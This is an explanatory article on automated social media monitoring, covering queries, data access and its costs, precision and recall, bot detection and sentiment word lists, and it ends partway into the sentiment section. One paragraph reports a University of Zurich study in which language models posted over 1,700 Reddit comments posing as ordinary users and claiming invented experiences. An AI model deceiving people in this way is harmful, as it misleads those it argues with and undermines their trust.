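# Social media monitoring: how automated tools classify sentiment and detect events, how accurate they are, and what they mean for privacy

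## What social media monitoring is and how a monitoring system works

Social media monitoring is the automated collection and classification of posts on social media. Organisations use it to learn what people are saying about a subject, or to find out quickly when that changes. Vendors also sell it as "social listening". A monitoring tool searches one or more platforms for posts on a chosen subject, sorts them into categories such as complaint or praise, and reports the result as a chart, a list or an alert.

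Companies use these tools to track complaints and their brands' reputations. *Outage detection via real-time social stream analysis* (2012) describes a tool that Netflix engineers built to look for streaming outages using only public tweets. Emergency services look for early reports of fires and floods, health agencies track discussion of symptoms and vaccines, and election campaigns monitor how voters react to speeches. Police use similar software before protests. According to the *Managing Threats Project Report*, a study of British policing, officers filter posts for "threat words" such as "guns", "flares" and "knife", estimate how many people will turn up, and look for organisers, whom they do not always clearly distinguish from people who are merely influential online. They combine the results with existing databases and information from human sources. US immigration authorities buy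 commercial tools to examine individual people's posts.

### From press clippings to language models

Media monitoring is much older than the internet. Henry Romeike opened what Time's *The Press* called the world's first clipping service in London in 1881, and expanded to New York three years later. A clipping bureau sent its customers every newspaper item that mentioned their name, their products or a subject of their choice. In 1891, Romeike offered the poet Walt Whitman all the notices of his work that might appear in the United States and Canada. Early customers were mostly socialites, politicians and actors. Between the world wars, Time reported, only about a quarter of a bureau's revenue came from individuals reading about themselves, and the rest came from big business.

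Software made the same service possible for social media posts. Brandwatch, a British company, started in the mid-2000s. In 2007 the political scientist Gary King and Candace Fleming founded Crimson Hexagon, which used technology King had developed at Harvard. The two firms agreed to merge in October 2018, and Brandwatch (2018) put their combined recurring revenue at about $100 million a year. Digiday's *How social listening platforms have evolved through consolidation* described that deal and others of the same year as signs of a maturing market. Brandwatch says the merged company later sold for $450 million.

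Governments also wanted to monitor social media, but for other reasons. *#Intelligence* (Omand, Bartlett and Miller, 2012), a paper for the London think tank Demos, named the practice "social media intelligence", or SOCMINT. David Omand, a former senior British intelligence official, and his co-authors wanted SOCMINT to become a permanent part of intelligence work, provided the state argued for it in public and gave it a clear legal basis. Omand told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, that marketing firms, police and public health departments were already doing this kind of analysis.

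The classifiers in commercial tools, which are programs that assign each post to one of a set of categories, were weak for a long time. Grizāne, Isupova and Vorteil (2022), in *Social Media Monitoring Tools*, reviewed eight products for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in the winter of 2021–22. They judged that sentiment analysis, which labels the attitude of a post as positive, neutral or negative, was at an early stage in all eight and lacked accuracy, especially on politics. A tool might mark a post as negative because it contained the word "war", without showing which side its author blamed. Vendors have since added language models, systems trained on large amounts of text that can classify posts from written instructions. An operator can now type "count this as a complaint only if the author's own tap water is affected", where before someone had to label thousands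 of example posts. This makes classification much easier to set up, but a tool still can't classify posts it never collected.

### The stages, from query to decision

The managers of a city's water company might want to know within minutes if something has gone wrong with the water, and every few months what customers think of the service. Some customers phone the company, but others post "brown water from the kitchen tap AGAIN" to their friends without mentioning the company, so it isn't notified. A monitoring tool can find such posts. Monitoring involves seven stages before the company acts: query, collection, filtering, classification, aggregation, alert and human decision.

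The query is the rule that determines which posts the tool fetches. Most tools take Boolean queries, which join words with AND, OR and NOT. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Using Social Media to Help Manage Water Quality Issues* (2022) gives water utilities several sample queries. One fetches posts that contain "tap" and "water" along with any of "dirty", "discolored", "color", "brown" or "yellow". The guide also recommends excluding posts with words such as "lake", "pool", "swimming" and "river", because many posts about water have nothing to do with taps. But contamination can begin at the source, so another sample query looks for posts that mention both illness after drinking water and a lake, river or spill. A utility that excluded "river" from every query would miss reports that mention one.

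A carelessly chosen exclusion can remove the posts a query is meant to find. *Customer Complaints-Based Water Quality Analysis*, a study that trained classifiers on tweets about water, adapted the EPA keywords and added its own words to exclude, among them "good", "clear" and "sweet". That rule removes complaints such as "the water isn't clear" and "this water is not good", and "sweet" is on EPA's list of tastes that customers complain about. The rule also removes praise. This may be harmless when searching for faults, but a company that reused the query to measure customers' opinion would get a negative result whatever its customers thought.

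Monitoring tools usually collect posts through a platform's application programming interface (API), the official channel through which it supplies data to other software. The data they receive depends on the platform. Grizāne and colleagues found that some posts reached the tools hours or a day late, a delay that doesn't matter for a quarterly report but makes a fast alert impossible.

Filtering then removes irrelevant posts, such as duplicates, advertisements and posts from another city with the same name. These can make up most of what was collected. In the water study, filtering cut about 128,000 tweets to about 39,000. Location is particularly hard for a local company to determine, because a post includes coordinates only if its author has allowed it.

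Next, the classifier assigns each remaining post to a category. EPA sorts water complaints into four: illness, taste or odour, dirty or discoloured water, and unusual appearance such as particles or an oily film. Older kinds of classifier learn these categories from examples that people have labelled, including any they have labelled wrongly. The water study's example of a colour complaint is a tweet that begins "Reporter muddies the waters and complains about muddy water", and its example of an illness complaint is a remark about how a healthy colon absorbs water. Neither post seems to report a problem with tap water. A program trained on many such labels would count similar metaphors as complaints, and a test against the same labels would score that as correct.

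Aggregation turns the classified posts into numbers, such as complaints per hour or the share of negative posts in a month. The alert stage compares these numbers with thresholds. EPA suggests working out how many posts are usual in a day or a week and alerting staff when the count goes above that. Its example is DC Water, the utility in Washington, DC. On 12 July 2018, pressure in DC Water's system dropped at 8:30 p.m. The utility received ten tweets about it in the first half hour, and 55 before it publicly advised customers to boil their water. The July average was about 18 tweets a day. DC Water was following up reports by 9:04 and had fixed the fault by 9:40.

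An alert threshold that suits one user can be useless to another. When Grizāne and colleagues reviewed Brandwatch, it could alert a customer if more than 1,000 people suddenly began talking about one thing. At that setting, it would not have sent an alert during DC Water's evening. EPA reports, however, that utilities often act on a single social media complaint because they worry about their image.

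In the last step, a person follows up. In EPA's scheme, a customer service representative contacts the person who posted, collects details and explains ordinary causes, such as rust after the company has flushed its pipes, while a supervisor helps to investigate alerts. EPA asks staff who rely on manual keyword searches to run them at least once a week. DC Water's fault lasted 70 minutes, so a weekly search cannot replace an automatic alert for that kind of event.

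Each stage of a monitoring system works only on the output of the stage before it, so a small error can grow. Suppose a water company monitors posts for reports of discoloured water, and a city councillor called Brown gives a speech about the price of tap water. The query collects posts about the speech because they contain "tap", "water" and "brown". The filter keeps them because they are recent, local and not duplicates. A crude classifier labels them as reports of discoloured water, the hourly count jumps, the system sends an alert, and an engineer goes out to flush a clean main. Anyone who read five of the posts would have caught the error.

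Missed posts are harder to catch than false alarms, which staff see every day. Suppose customers in one district mostly write in Spanish and the query contains only English words. The tool fetches none of their Spanish complaints, the map shows the district as quiet, and the person reading the results sees nothing that would raise a doubt. Staff find out what the tool misses only if they look for it some other way.

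### Counting the errors

For example, the company has people read 100 posts that the tool collected, and they find 20 real complaints about the water. The tool flagged 24 of the same 100 posts as complaints.

| | Tool flagged it | Tool did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaint | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not a complaint | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a tool checks 100 posts for complaints. Twenty are real complaints, and the tool flags 16 of them along with 8 other posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real complaints, which is 16 of 24, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of real complaints that the tool flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of other posts that it flags, which is 8 of 80, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of all posts that are real complaints, which is 20 percent.

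The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the one it rated most likely to match. When there are several categories, researchers often average the F1 scores for each to get the macro-F1. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is a poor measure when the target posts are rare. In this example the tool's accuracy is 88 percent, but a tool that never flagged anything would still score 80 percent.

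Scores like these measure one stage at a time. In the water study, the best classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.95 at separating related tweets from unrelated ones, and most of the better ones reached about 0.83 at identifying the type of complaint. If a tool ran two such classifiers in a row, with a recall of about 95 percent at the first step and 84 percent at the second, and their errors were independent, it would put about 80 of every 100 real complaints under the right heading. This estimate covers only the complaints that the query collected, and it assumes the study's labels are correct.

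Precision also depends on the base rate, here the share of collected posts that are real complaints, which a vendor can't know in advance. If only 20 of every 1,000 posts are real complaints in a quiet month, a tool that still finds 80 percent of complaints and wrongly flags 10 percent of other posts will catch 16 complaints and raise 98 false alarms. Precision falls from 67 percent to 14 percent, and the staff who read the alerts will say the tool has got worse, even though its error rates are the same.

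### Three uses and the accuracy each one needs

Whether such a tool is good enough depends on what the company does with the output.

One use of monitoring is to measure opinion across a population. *Considering Water Quality in Oklahoma*, from Oklahoma State University Extension, describes how researchers at the university collected posts about tap water with a commercial tool called NetBase to learn how people in the state saw their water quality. For this purpose, mistakes about single posts matter little as long as the total is right, and some of them cancel out. The tool in the table reported 24 complaints where there were 20, because the four it missed partly offset the eight it wrongly added. Changes over time are harder to measure. If real complaints rose from 20 to 30 in every 100 posts, the same tool would report a rise from 24 to 31, understating the change by almost a third. People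 who post are also an unrepresentative sample of the people who drink the water, and no classifier corrects for that.

Detecting an event requires less accuracy. DC Water's ten tweets in half an hour compared with an average of fewer than one. A classifier that missed half of them would still have found five, and because it would also miss half the posts on ordinary days, the jump would be proportionally just as large. Event detection fails when the errors themselves come in a burst, as with Councillor Brown. A false alert wastes an engineer's evening, provided that someone checks it before the company warns the whole city.

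The third use is to judge a person. Suppose that after an attack on one of its staff, the water company wants the tool to identify customers who intend harm, and that there are 10 among 100,000 accounts. With the same recall and false positive rate, the tool finds 8 of the 10 but also flags 9,999 people who intend no harm. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged intend harm. The errors can't cancel out as they can in a total, and there is no burst of posts to stand out from the background. Each mistake affects a particular customer, who may be visited by the police and may never learn why.

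## Collecting the posts and removing those that do not belong

In late 2026, the posts an operator can collect depend heavily on who the operator is. A university researcher can search public Facebook posts for free through a service run by Meta, Facebook's owner, but a water company cannot use that service even for a fee. Both can buy posts from X, formerly Twitter.

### Buying, scraping and open feeds

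Collecting posts used to be cheaper. Twitter gave academics free access through its API until 2023, and Meta let researchers and journalists follow public posts with a tool called CrowdTangle until 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the years since as a "post-API" environment, in which demand for independent evidence about platforms has outgrown the ways to get it. A British taskforce's report on the problem, with Boutopoulou as lead author, mainly concludes that researchers still face significant barriers, even on subjects such as children's wellbeing and national security, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

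X now charges half a US cent for each post a customer reads and one cent for each user profile. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells a competing service, checked these prices in October and found them unchanged. A query that returns 10,000 posts in a week therefore costs $50. If the tool also fetches every author's profile, to guess where they live or whether the account is automated, and no author posts twice, the cost is $150. X normally charges once for a post that a customer fetches several times on the same day. It charges by the request, not by the post, to count the posts that match a query, so an operator can find out for a cent or less how much a wider query would cost before paying for the posts.

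The new prices help small users most. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an assessment by a Brazilian university laboratory, lists the earlier plans as $200 a month for up to 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month for up to a million. Posts are now half a cent each, so 15,000 cost $75, but a million still cost $5,000, and profiles are extra. NetLab UFRJ warns that the new system may be even more burdensome for some purposes.

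X also limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million post reads a month, which would cost $15,000, and restricts what they can use the plan for. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, found that X's terms aim the plan at "hobbyists, commercial prototyping, initial development" and applications with few users. Other commercial uses need an Enterprise contract, so a utility that permanently ran its complaint monitoring on the pay-per-use plan might break the terms. Enterprise contracts have negotiated prices and no cap on reads.

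Most companies never deal with X directly. They subscribe to a monitoring tool whose vendor has its own contracts with the platforms. Grizāne and colleagues found in 2022 that some vendors had wider arrangements than others. Meta released only public pages on Facebook and commercial pages on Instagram to monitoring tools, though some tools offered workarounds. Before signing, a customer should ask which accounts the tool covers on each platform, because a tool that includes Facebook may show none of the posts that ordinary people write on their own profiles.

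Scraping collects posts without paying the platform for them. A program opens public web pages and copies the posts. The operator has to pay for engineers and computers, and repair the program whenever the site changes its layout or blocks it. Platforms commonly forbid scraping in their terms of service, and whether it is legal depends on the country and the purpose. Researchers can also use scraping to check official data. Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, reports that researchers who compared scraped data with data from the platforms' own APIs have repeatedly found the APIs incomplete and unreliable.

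Unlike X, Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles the old Twitter, publishes a live feed of its users' public posts that anyone can connect to without paying or applying. The feed is excellent for learning how a monitoring system works, but it is a poor way to find the customers of one city's water company because few of them use Bluesky.

Boutopoulou adds another method, data donation, in which people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. These records can include data that does not appear in any public feed. But they come only from volunteers and mostly describe the past, so they suit research better than alerts.

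### Access for researchers

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with a search tool called the Meta Content Library and an accompanying API. When Meta announced the change, Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) pointed out that for-profit news organisations, which had used CrowdTangle, would lose access. Meta still gives access only to people at academic or other non-profit institutions that do scientific or public interest research. A French body, the Secure Data Access Center, reviews the applications.

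The library gives successful applicants access to public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and to channels on WhatsApp. They can also search for words inside images on Facebook and Instagram. The library includes personal profiles only if they have at least 100 followers or, except on Threads, are verified. A researcher studying complaints about tap water will therefore miss an unverified customer with 60 followers, who may be more typical of customers than one with 6,000.

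Meta also controls where the analysis takes place. Researchers can download only posts by widely known people and organisations, such as Facebook pages with 15,000 or more followers. They must analyse everything else inside a secure computing environment, so they cannot feed it into their own monitoring tool. They can retrieve up to 500,000 search results a week, including downloads, according to *Meta Content Library*, a guide by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. Meta's own environment is free. The alternative, at the University of Michigan's Social Media Archive, costs new users $1,000 to set up and $371 a month, according to SOMAR (2026), or $5,452 for the first year.

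The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, also gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, requires these platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, in real time where technically possible. Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, covers data that is not public, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), researchers seeking public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or to minors. Companies cannot use either route to find out what customers think of them.

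X resisted the first of these duties, and the European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for that. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the Commission's reasons, which a committee of the US House of Representatives had published. For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It had three employees working on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. It also rejected people for working outside the EU, although the law does not require applicants to work there. For $5,000 a month, anyone could buy data equivalent to what X was withholding from researchers.

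X then had to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* reports that X promised eligible researchers free API access, faster vetting, and terms that let them scrape public data without breaking their contract. However, Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* notes that X has not given researchers a positive right to scrape and might still block their programs by technical means. CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* reports that the board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches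 accepted by EU Commission* (2026) puts the deadline at six months, so X has until about mid-January 2027.

Among other platforms, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of the data applications that one project tracked, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers report these outcomes themselves, so the figures may leave out people who gave up early. Approval doesn't guarantee good data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, and that loosening its safeguards would conflict with EU data protection law.

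National regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data under Article 40(4) by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Bruns (2026) reported from a conference in Hamburg, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, that regulators had approved none. One team described its rejection in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). It applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed five of the seven conditions. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

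| Route | Cost | What it covers | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, pay-per-use | $0.005 a post | Public posts on X, up to 3 million a month | Mainly small projects and prototypes |
| Enterprise contract or vendor's tool | Negotiated, or a subscription | No cap on reads at X; elsewhere, whatever the vendor's contracts allow | Paying customers |
| Scraping | Engineers and computers | What public pages show | Platforms' terms usually forbid it; X has promised an exception for eligible researchers |
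| Bluesky's open feed | Free | Public posts on a small network | Anyone |
| Meta Content Library | Free in Meta's environment | Public posts, with a follower threshold for personal profiles | Approved non-profit researchers |
| DSA, Article 40 | Free for public data | Public data; non-public data after vetting | Independent researchers studying systemic risks in the EU |

### Who and what the collection misses

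Even a complete feed of one platform's posts covers only the people who use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, a survey of about 5,000 adults in the United States, found that 84 percent used YouTube, 71 percent Facebook, 50 percent Instagram, 37 percent TikTok, 21 percent X and 4 percent Bluesky. Eighty percent of adults under 30 used Instagram, compared with 19 percent of those aged 65 or over. X is the easiest big platform for a company to buy posts from, but about four in five American adults don't use it.

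Most people with an account rarely post. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets by American adults. A chart of opinion on such a platform mostly reflects its most active users, unless the analyst counts each person once.

Monitoring tools never collect posts from private accounts or closed groups, and whether they include posts that people later delete depends on the vendor. Grizāne and colleagues explain that some vendors store posts as they arrive and keep them after the author deletes them, while others fetch old posts again when a customer asks. If 50 people complained about brown water on Monday and 15 deleted their posts on Wednesday once the water ran clear, a later report from the first kind of vendor would show 50 complaints. A report from the second kind would show 35, and the water company might conclude that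 the fault was smaller than it was.

Video makes up a growing part of what people post and is hard to find with a text query. For example, if someone complains about their tap water by filming a glass of brown water and writing only "again??", a search for "tap" or "water" will miss the post. A tool can find it only by transcribing any speech or recognising what the video shows. Searching the text inside images, as Meta's library does, helps with screenshots and captions but not with a video like this one.

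Location is often missing as well. In *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Fred Morstatter and colleagues studied 1.28 million tweets about the war in Syria, of which only 1.45 percent had coordinates. Twitter removed most precise location tagging in 2019. Tools therefore guess location from the profile, the language, or place names in the text. Each method introduces its own errors. For example, someone whose profile says "Leeds born and bred" may now live in Spain.

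Morstatter's team mainly studied another gap, the one between a sample and the whole. At the time, Twitter offered a free stream of posts matching a query, capped at about one percent of all tweets at any moment. It also sold the complete feed, known as the "firehose". For 28 days in December 2011 and January 2012, the team collected tweets from both using the same search terms. The free stream delivered about 529,000 of the 1.28 million matching tweets, or 41 percent.

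The missing posts were not a random selection. The free stream covered a smaller share of posts on the busiest days, because it hit its cap. It gave a fair picture of the long list of popular hashtags but could get the top few wrong, and random samples that the team drew from the full feed did better. The free stream did, however, contain about 90 percent of tweets with coordinates. X has since withdrawn the stream, so these figures no longer apply, but any capped collection still risks the same distortion. A tool that hits its cap during an emergency will undercount the posts about it.

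### The words in the query

The operator chooses the query, and people are poor at guessing which words others will use. Gary King, Patrick Lam and Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly students of politics, to list keywords that would find posts about President Obama's health care law. About two thirds of the words on the combined list came from only one person each. Each participant would have collected a different set of posts and could have reached a different conclusion from them. The researchers also note that writers in China who want to avoid censorship replace the word for "freedom" with similar-looking characters that mean "eye field", which an outsider would be unlikely to search for.

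A query biases the results when the posts it finds differ from those it misses. Suppose 10,000 posts in a week are about a city's tap water, and a query catches 6,000 of them. Because the query includes words like "brown" and "dirty", 70 percent of the posts it catches are negative, compared with 30 percent of the 4,000 it misses. The true share is 54 percent (4,200 plus 1,200 negative posts out of 10,000), but the tool reports 70 percent. Collecting for a whole year will not fix this, because the query will keep missing the same kind of post.

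In *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016) collected 171 million tweets that mentioned Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton during the 2016 American presidential election, and sorted 239 hashtags by the side they favoured. Tweets that used only hashtags favouring Trump outnumbered those that used only hashtags favouring Clinton by 9.6 million to 3.0 million, so an analyst who searched by hashtag would have put Trump's share at 76 percent. Counting the people who used those hashtags, instead of their tweets, cut his share to 58 percent. When the researchers used a classifier to assign every user in the collection to a side, Clinton was ahead for most of the period. Trump's supporters used campaign hashtags more, and the sorted hashtags appeared in only 30 percent of the tweets that had any hashtag.

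Several methods find search terms that the person writing a query might not think of. Bovet and colleagues looked for hashtags that appeared in the same tweets as ones they already knew. Someone who starts with #brownwater might find a tag for a local water main and search for that next. This works only for subjects that attract hashtags, and few people add one to a complaint about their tap water.

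King, Lam and Roberts propose a method that needs no hashtags. The operator starts with a set of posts that are certainly relevant and collects a much broader set, for example every post that mentions the city and water. A classifier learns to recognise the relevant posts and picks out similar ones in the broad set. The program then lists the words that best separate these posts from the rest. A person reads the list, keeps the useful words and runs the process again. The researchers deliberately left this choice to a person because a word can be a good statistical match and still be unrelated to the subject.

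Language models allow an operator to rely less on keywords. In *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge posts by their meaning, aiming to predict how many visitors from mainland China would come to Hong Kong for concerts and fireworks. Earlier studies had selected posts by time, place and hashtag, which works for people already at a stadium but can miss the posts people read when planning a trip, which were written days earlier and somewhere else. A water company could similarly collect every local post containing the word "water" and ask a model which ones concern the supply. It would still have to buy all those posts, and it would miss any post about the supply that doesn't use the word.

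### Measuring what the query caught and missed

An operator can estimate both kinds of error in an afternoon by reading a sample of posts. Suppose the water company's query returns 10,000 posts in a week. Staff read 400 of them, chosen at random, and judge 240 to be about the water supply. That is 60 percent, so about 6,000 of the 10,000 are relevant.

To estimate what the query missed, the staff need relevant posts that they found in some other way. They might read everything posted from a few neighbourhoods during certain hours, or the replies to the company's own account. Suppose they gather 200 relevant posts like this, and the query had caught 120 of them. Its recall is then 60 percent. If 6,000 posts are 60 percent of the total, the total is

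6,000 / 0.60 = 10,000

relevant posts, and the query missed about 4,000 of them.

Both samples are small, so these figures are approximate. With 240 relevant posts out of 400, the true share probably lies between 55 and 65 percent. With 120 out of 200, recall probably lies between 53 and 67 percent. Together, these ranges imply roughly 8,700 to 11,500 relevant posts. Finding more posts by other means would narrow this range more than reading more of the collected posts, because recall is the less certain estimate.

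A bigger danger is that the second set was not independent of the query. If staff found their 200 posts by searching for "tap water", the original query's recall will look too high because the two searches share words. Replies to the company's account have a similar fault, because people who write to the company usually name it. Reading every post from one area is slower but avoids both problems.

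The best way to improve the query is to read the 80 posts it missed. Suppose 30 of them say "faucet" instead of "tap", the word in the query. Adding "faucet" would let the query catch 150 of the 200 posts, raising recall to 75 percent, or about 7,500 of the 10,000 relevant posts. If the new word brings in 4,000 extra posts, 1,500 of them relevant, the share of relevant posts falls from 60 to about 54 percent, and the weekly bill from X rises from $50 to $70. For a safety alert, the higher recall is worth the extra irrelevant posts and the $20. The staff should measure the new recall on a fresh set of posts, because they chose "faucet" by reading these.

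### Removing duplicates and spam

After filtering for relevance, the tool removes repeats. It can easily find exact copies by comparing the texts directly. For near-copies, a common method breaks each post into overlapping groups of three words and measures the share of groups that two posts have in common. "Brown water from the kitchen tap again" has seven words and so contains five groups. The same post with "today" added at the end contains six, including all five from the first. The two posts therefore share five of six distinct groups, or 83 percent. A tool that treats anything above 80 percent as a copy would keep only one of them.

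Whether a tool should remove duplicate posts depends on what the operator is counting. If thirty neighbours each write "no water on Elm Street", removing 29 of the posts would delete the burst the water company needs to see. Counting different accounts is safer here than counting different texts. Reposts are also hard to interpret, because a thousand people who share one complaint may agree with it or may be mocking it. A sensible tool keeps copies and reposts but marks them, so the operator can count with and without them.

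Spam is usually easier to recognise. A search for "brown water" will bring in sellers of filters, who post the same link many times a day from several accounts. A rule that removes posts containing any link shared more than, say, 20 times in a day will remove most of this spam. It will also remove posts linking to the company's page about the fault, which customers share during an outage, so the operator should exempt known addresses.

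### Automated accounts

To remove automated accounts, or bots, Bovet and colleagues kept only tweets sent from Twitter's official apps, which left 92 percent of the tweets. This rule is easy to understand and repeat, but it also removes people who post through other software and keeps any bot that uses an official app.

Researchers at Indiana University developed Botometer, the best-known bot detector. It scored how closely a Twitter account resembled known bots, based on features such as how often the account posted, its followers and its language. Many studies treated accounts above a certain score as bots.

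In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies*, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil (2022) inspected by hand hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots, and found no bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts already known to be human or automated. Its scores were imprecise, especially for languages other than English, and changed over time, so the same account could be classified as human one month and as a bot the next.

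Chris Hays and colleagues (2023) found that the bot detectors did so well in their makers' tests partly because of the test data. On most of the standard collections of labelled accounts, a few yes-or-no rules did nearly as well as the most elaborate detectors. Detectors trained on one collection did poorly on others because they had learned patterns from how that collection was gathered, which were of little help in recognising other bots.

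The problem is worse when bots are a small share of accounts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 accounts that post about the water company are bots, and a detector catches 80 percent of bots but wrongly flags 10 percent of people. It flags 40 bots and 95 people, so if the company deletes every post from a flagged account, about 70 percent of the accounts it excludes belong to people. They may well be the angriest customers, since a person who posts the same complaint twelve times in an evening behaves much like a bot.

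### The Cracker Barrel logo

Companies sometimes want to find that bots were behind a backlash. In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel replaced its logo, which showed a man leaning on a barrel, with a plain one showing only its name. Conservative commentators and many customers objected, and the company's shares fell about 7 percent in a day. President Trump urged the company to bring back the old logo, and it did so on 26 August.

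Afterwards PeakMetrics, a company that sells monitoring software, estimated that bots or probable bots had written 44.5 percent of about 52,000 posts on X about Cracker Barrel in the first 24 hours, and 49 percent of the posts that called for a boycott. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that bots had driven the outrage.

The 44.5 percent is the share of posts that a commercial detector flagged, so the share that came from bots depends on the detector's errors. If it catches 80 percent of posts by bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of posts by people, the true share of bot posts is (44.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 49 percent. If it catches the same 80 percent but wrongly flags 30 percent of posts by people, the true share is (44.5 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 29 percent. People who argue about politics online post often, repeat slogans and share the same links, so a high error rate is quite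 possible for them.

Another firm, Cyabra, estimated that about a fifth of the accounts in the discussion on X were fake. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one counts posts and the other counts accounts, and automated accounts post more than most people. But they differ enough that neither is a reliable measure of how much of the anger was fake.

Even by PeakMetrics's own figures, accounts it did not flag wrote about 29,000 posts in the first day. In September the company told investors that customer traffic had fallen about 8 percent since 19 August, around the time the new logo came out. Automated accounts may well have made the dispute look bigger, which could have influenced journalists and the company's managers. But the fall in traffic suggests that many real customers were unhappy, and a monitoring tool that deleted every flagged post would have understated the problem.

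### Posts written by AI

Duplicate posts used to reveal automated campaigns. A language model can now write a thousand differently worded complaints about the same logo, and the three-word comparison will find no duplicates among them. Publishing them is also cheap. X charges developers 1.5 cents to publish a post through its API, or 20 cents if the post contains a link, so ten thousand posts cost $150 without links and $2,000 with them. An operator who controls accounts through a web browser avoids these fees.

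The share of text written by AI varies widely by platform. Zhen Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it classified as AI-written rose from 1.8 to 37 percent on the essay site Medium and from 2.1 to 39 percent on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on the discussion site Reddit. Very little of this text can have been AI-written before ChatGPT launched, so the starting figures give a rough idea of how often the detector is wrong. The increases on Medium and Quora are far too large to be explained by errors at that rate, but the increase on Reddit might be partly due to them.

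Readers are not good at noticing posts written by AI. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some claimed personal experiences they could not have had. The researchers reported that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. The forum's moderators, who had not given permission, condemned the study as unethical.

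Programs that detect AI-written text can also be unfair to particular groups. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a 20-word post gives any of them much less text to analyse than an essay does. A water company that used one to clean its data could mistakenly remove complaints from immigrants.

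For monitoring, whether a real person is behind a post also matters more than who wrote the words. A customer with brown water may use a chatbot to put the complaint into good English, and someone may type an invented customer's complaint by hand. Operators therefore learn more from the account than from the style of the text. They can check whether the account existed before the dispute, whether it has ever posted about anything local, and whether many other accounts appeared on the same day and posted in the same order.

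An operator can measure how much the suspicious accounts affect the result by running the analysis with and without them. If 70 percent of the 6,000 relevant posts are negative and the figure drops to 68 percent without those accounts, removing them hardly affects the result. If it drops to 50 percent, somebody should read a hundred of the suspicious accounts before the company decides which figure to trust.

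## Classifying the sentiment of a post

After removing the spam, the water company still has to find the complaints among the remaining posts. One reads "Great, no water again. Thanks." A neighbour would recognise the sarcasm, but two of the five words are positive. Monitoring tools label such posts with a scored word list, a classifier trained on labelled posts, a fine-tuned transformer or a language model that follows instructions. Not all of these methods label this post correctly.

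### A scored word list

A word list gives each word a score, and a program adds up the scores of the words in a post. The best-known list for social media is VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). To build it, Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "LOL", and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

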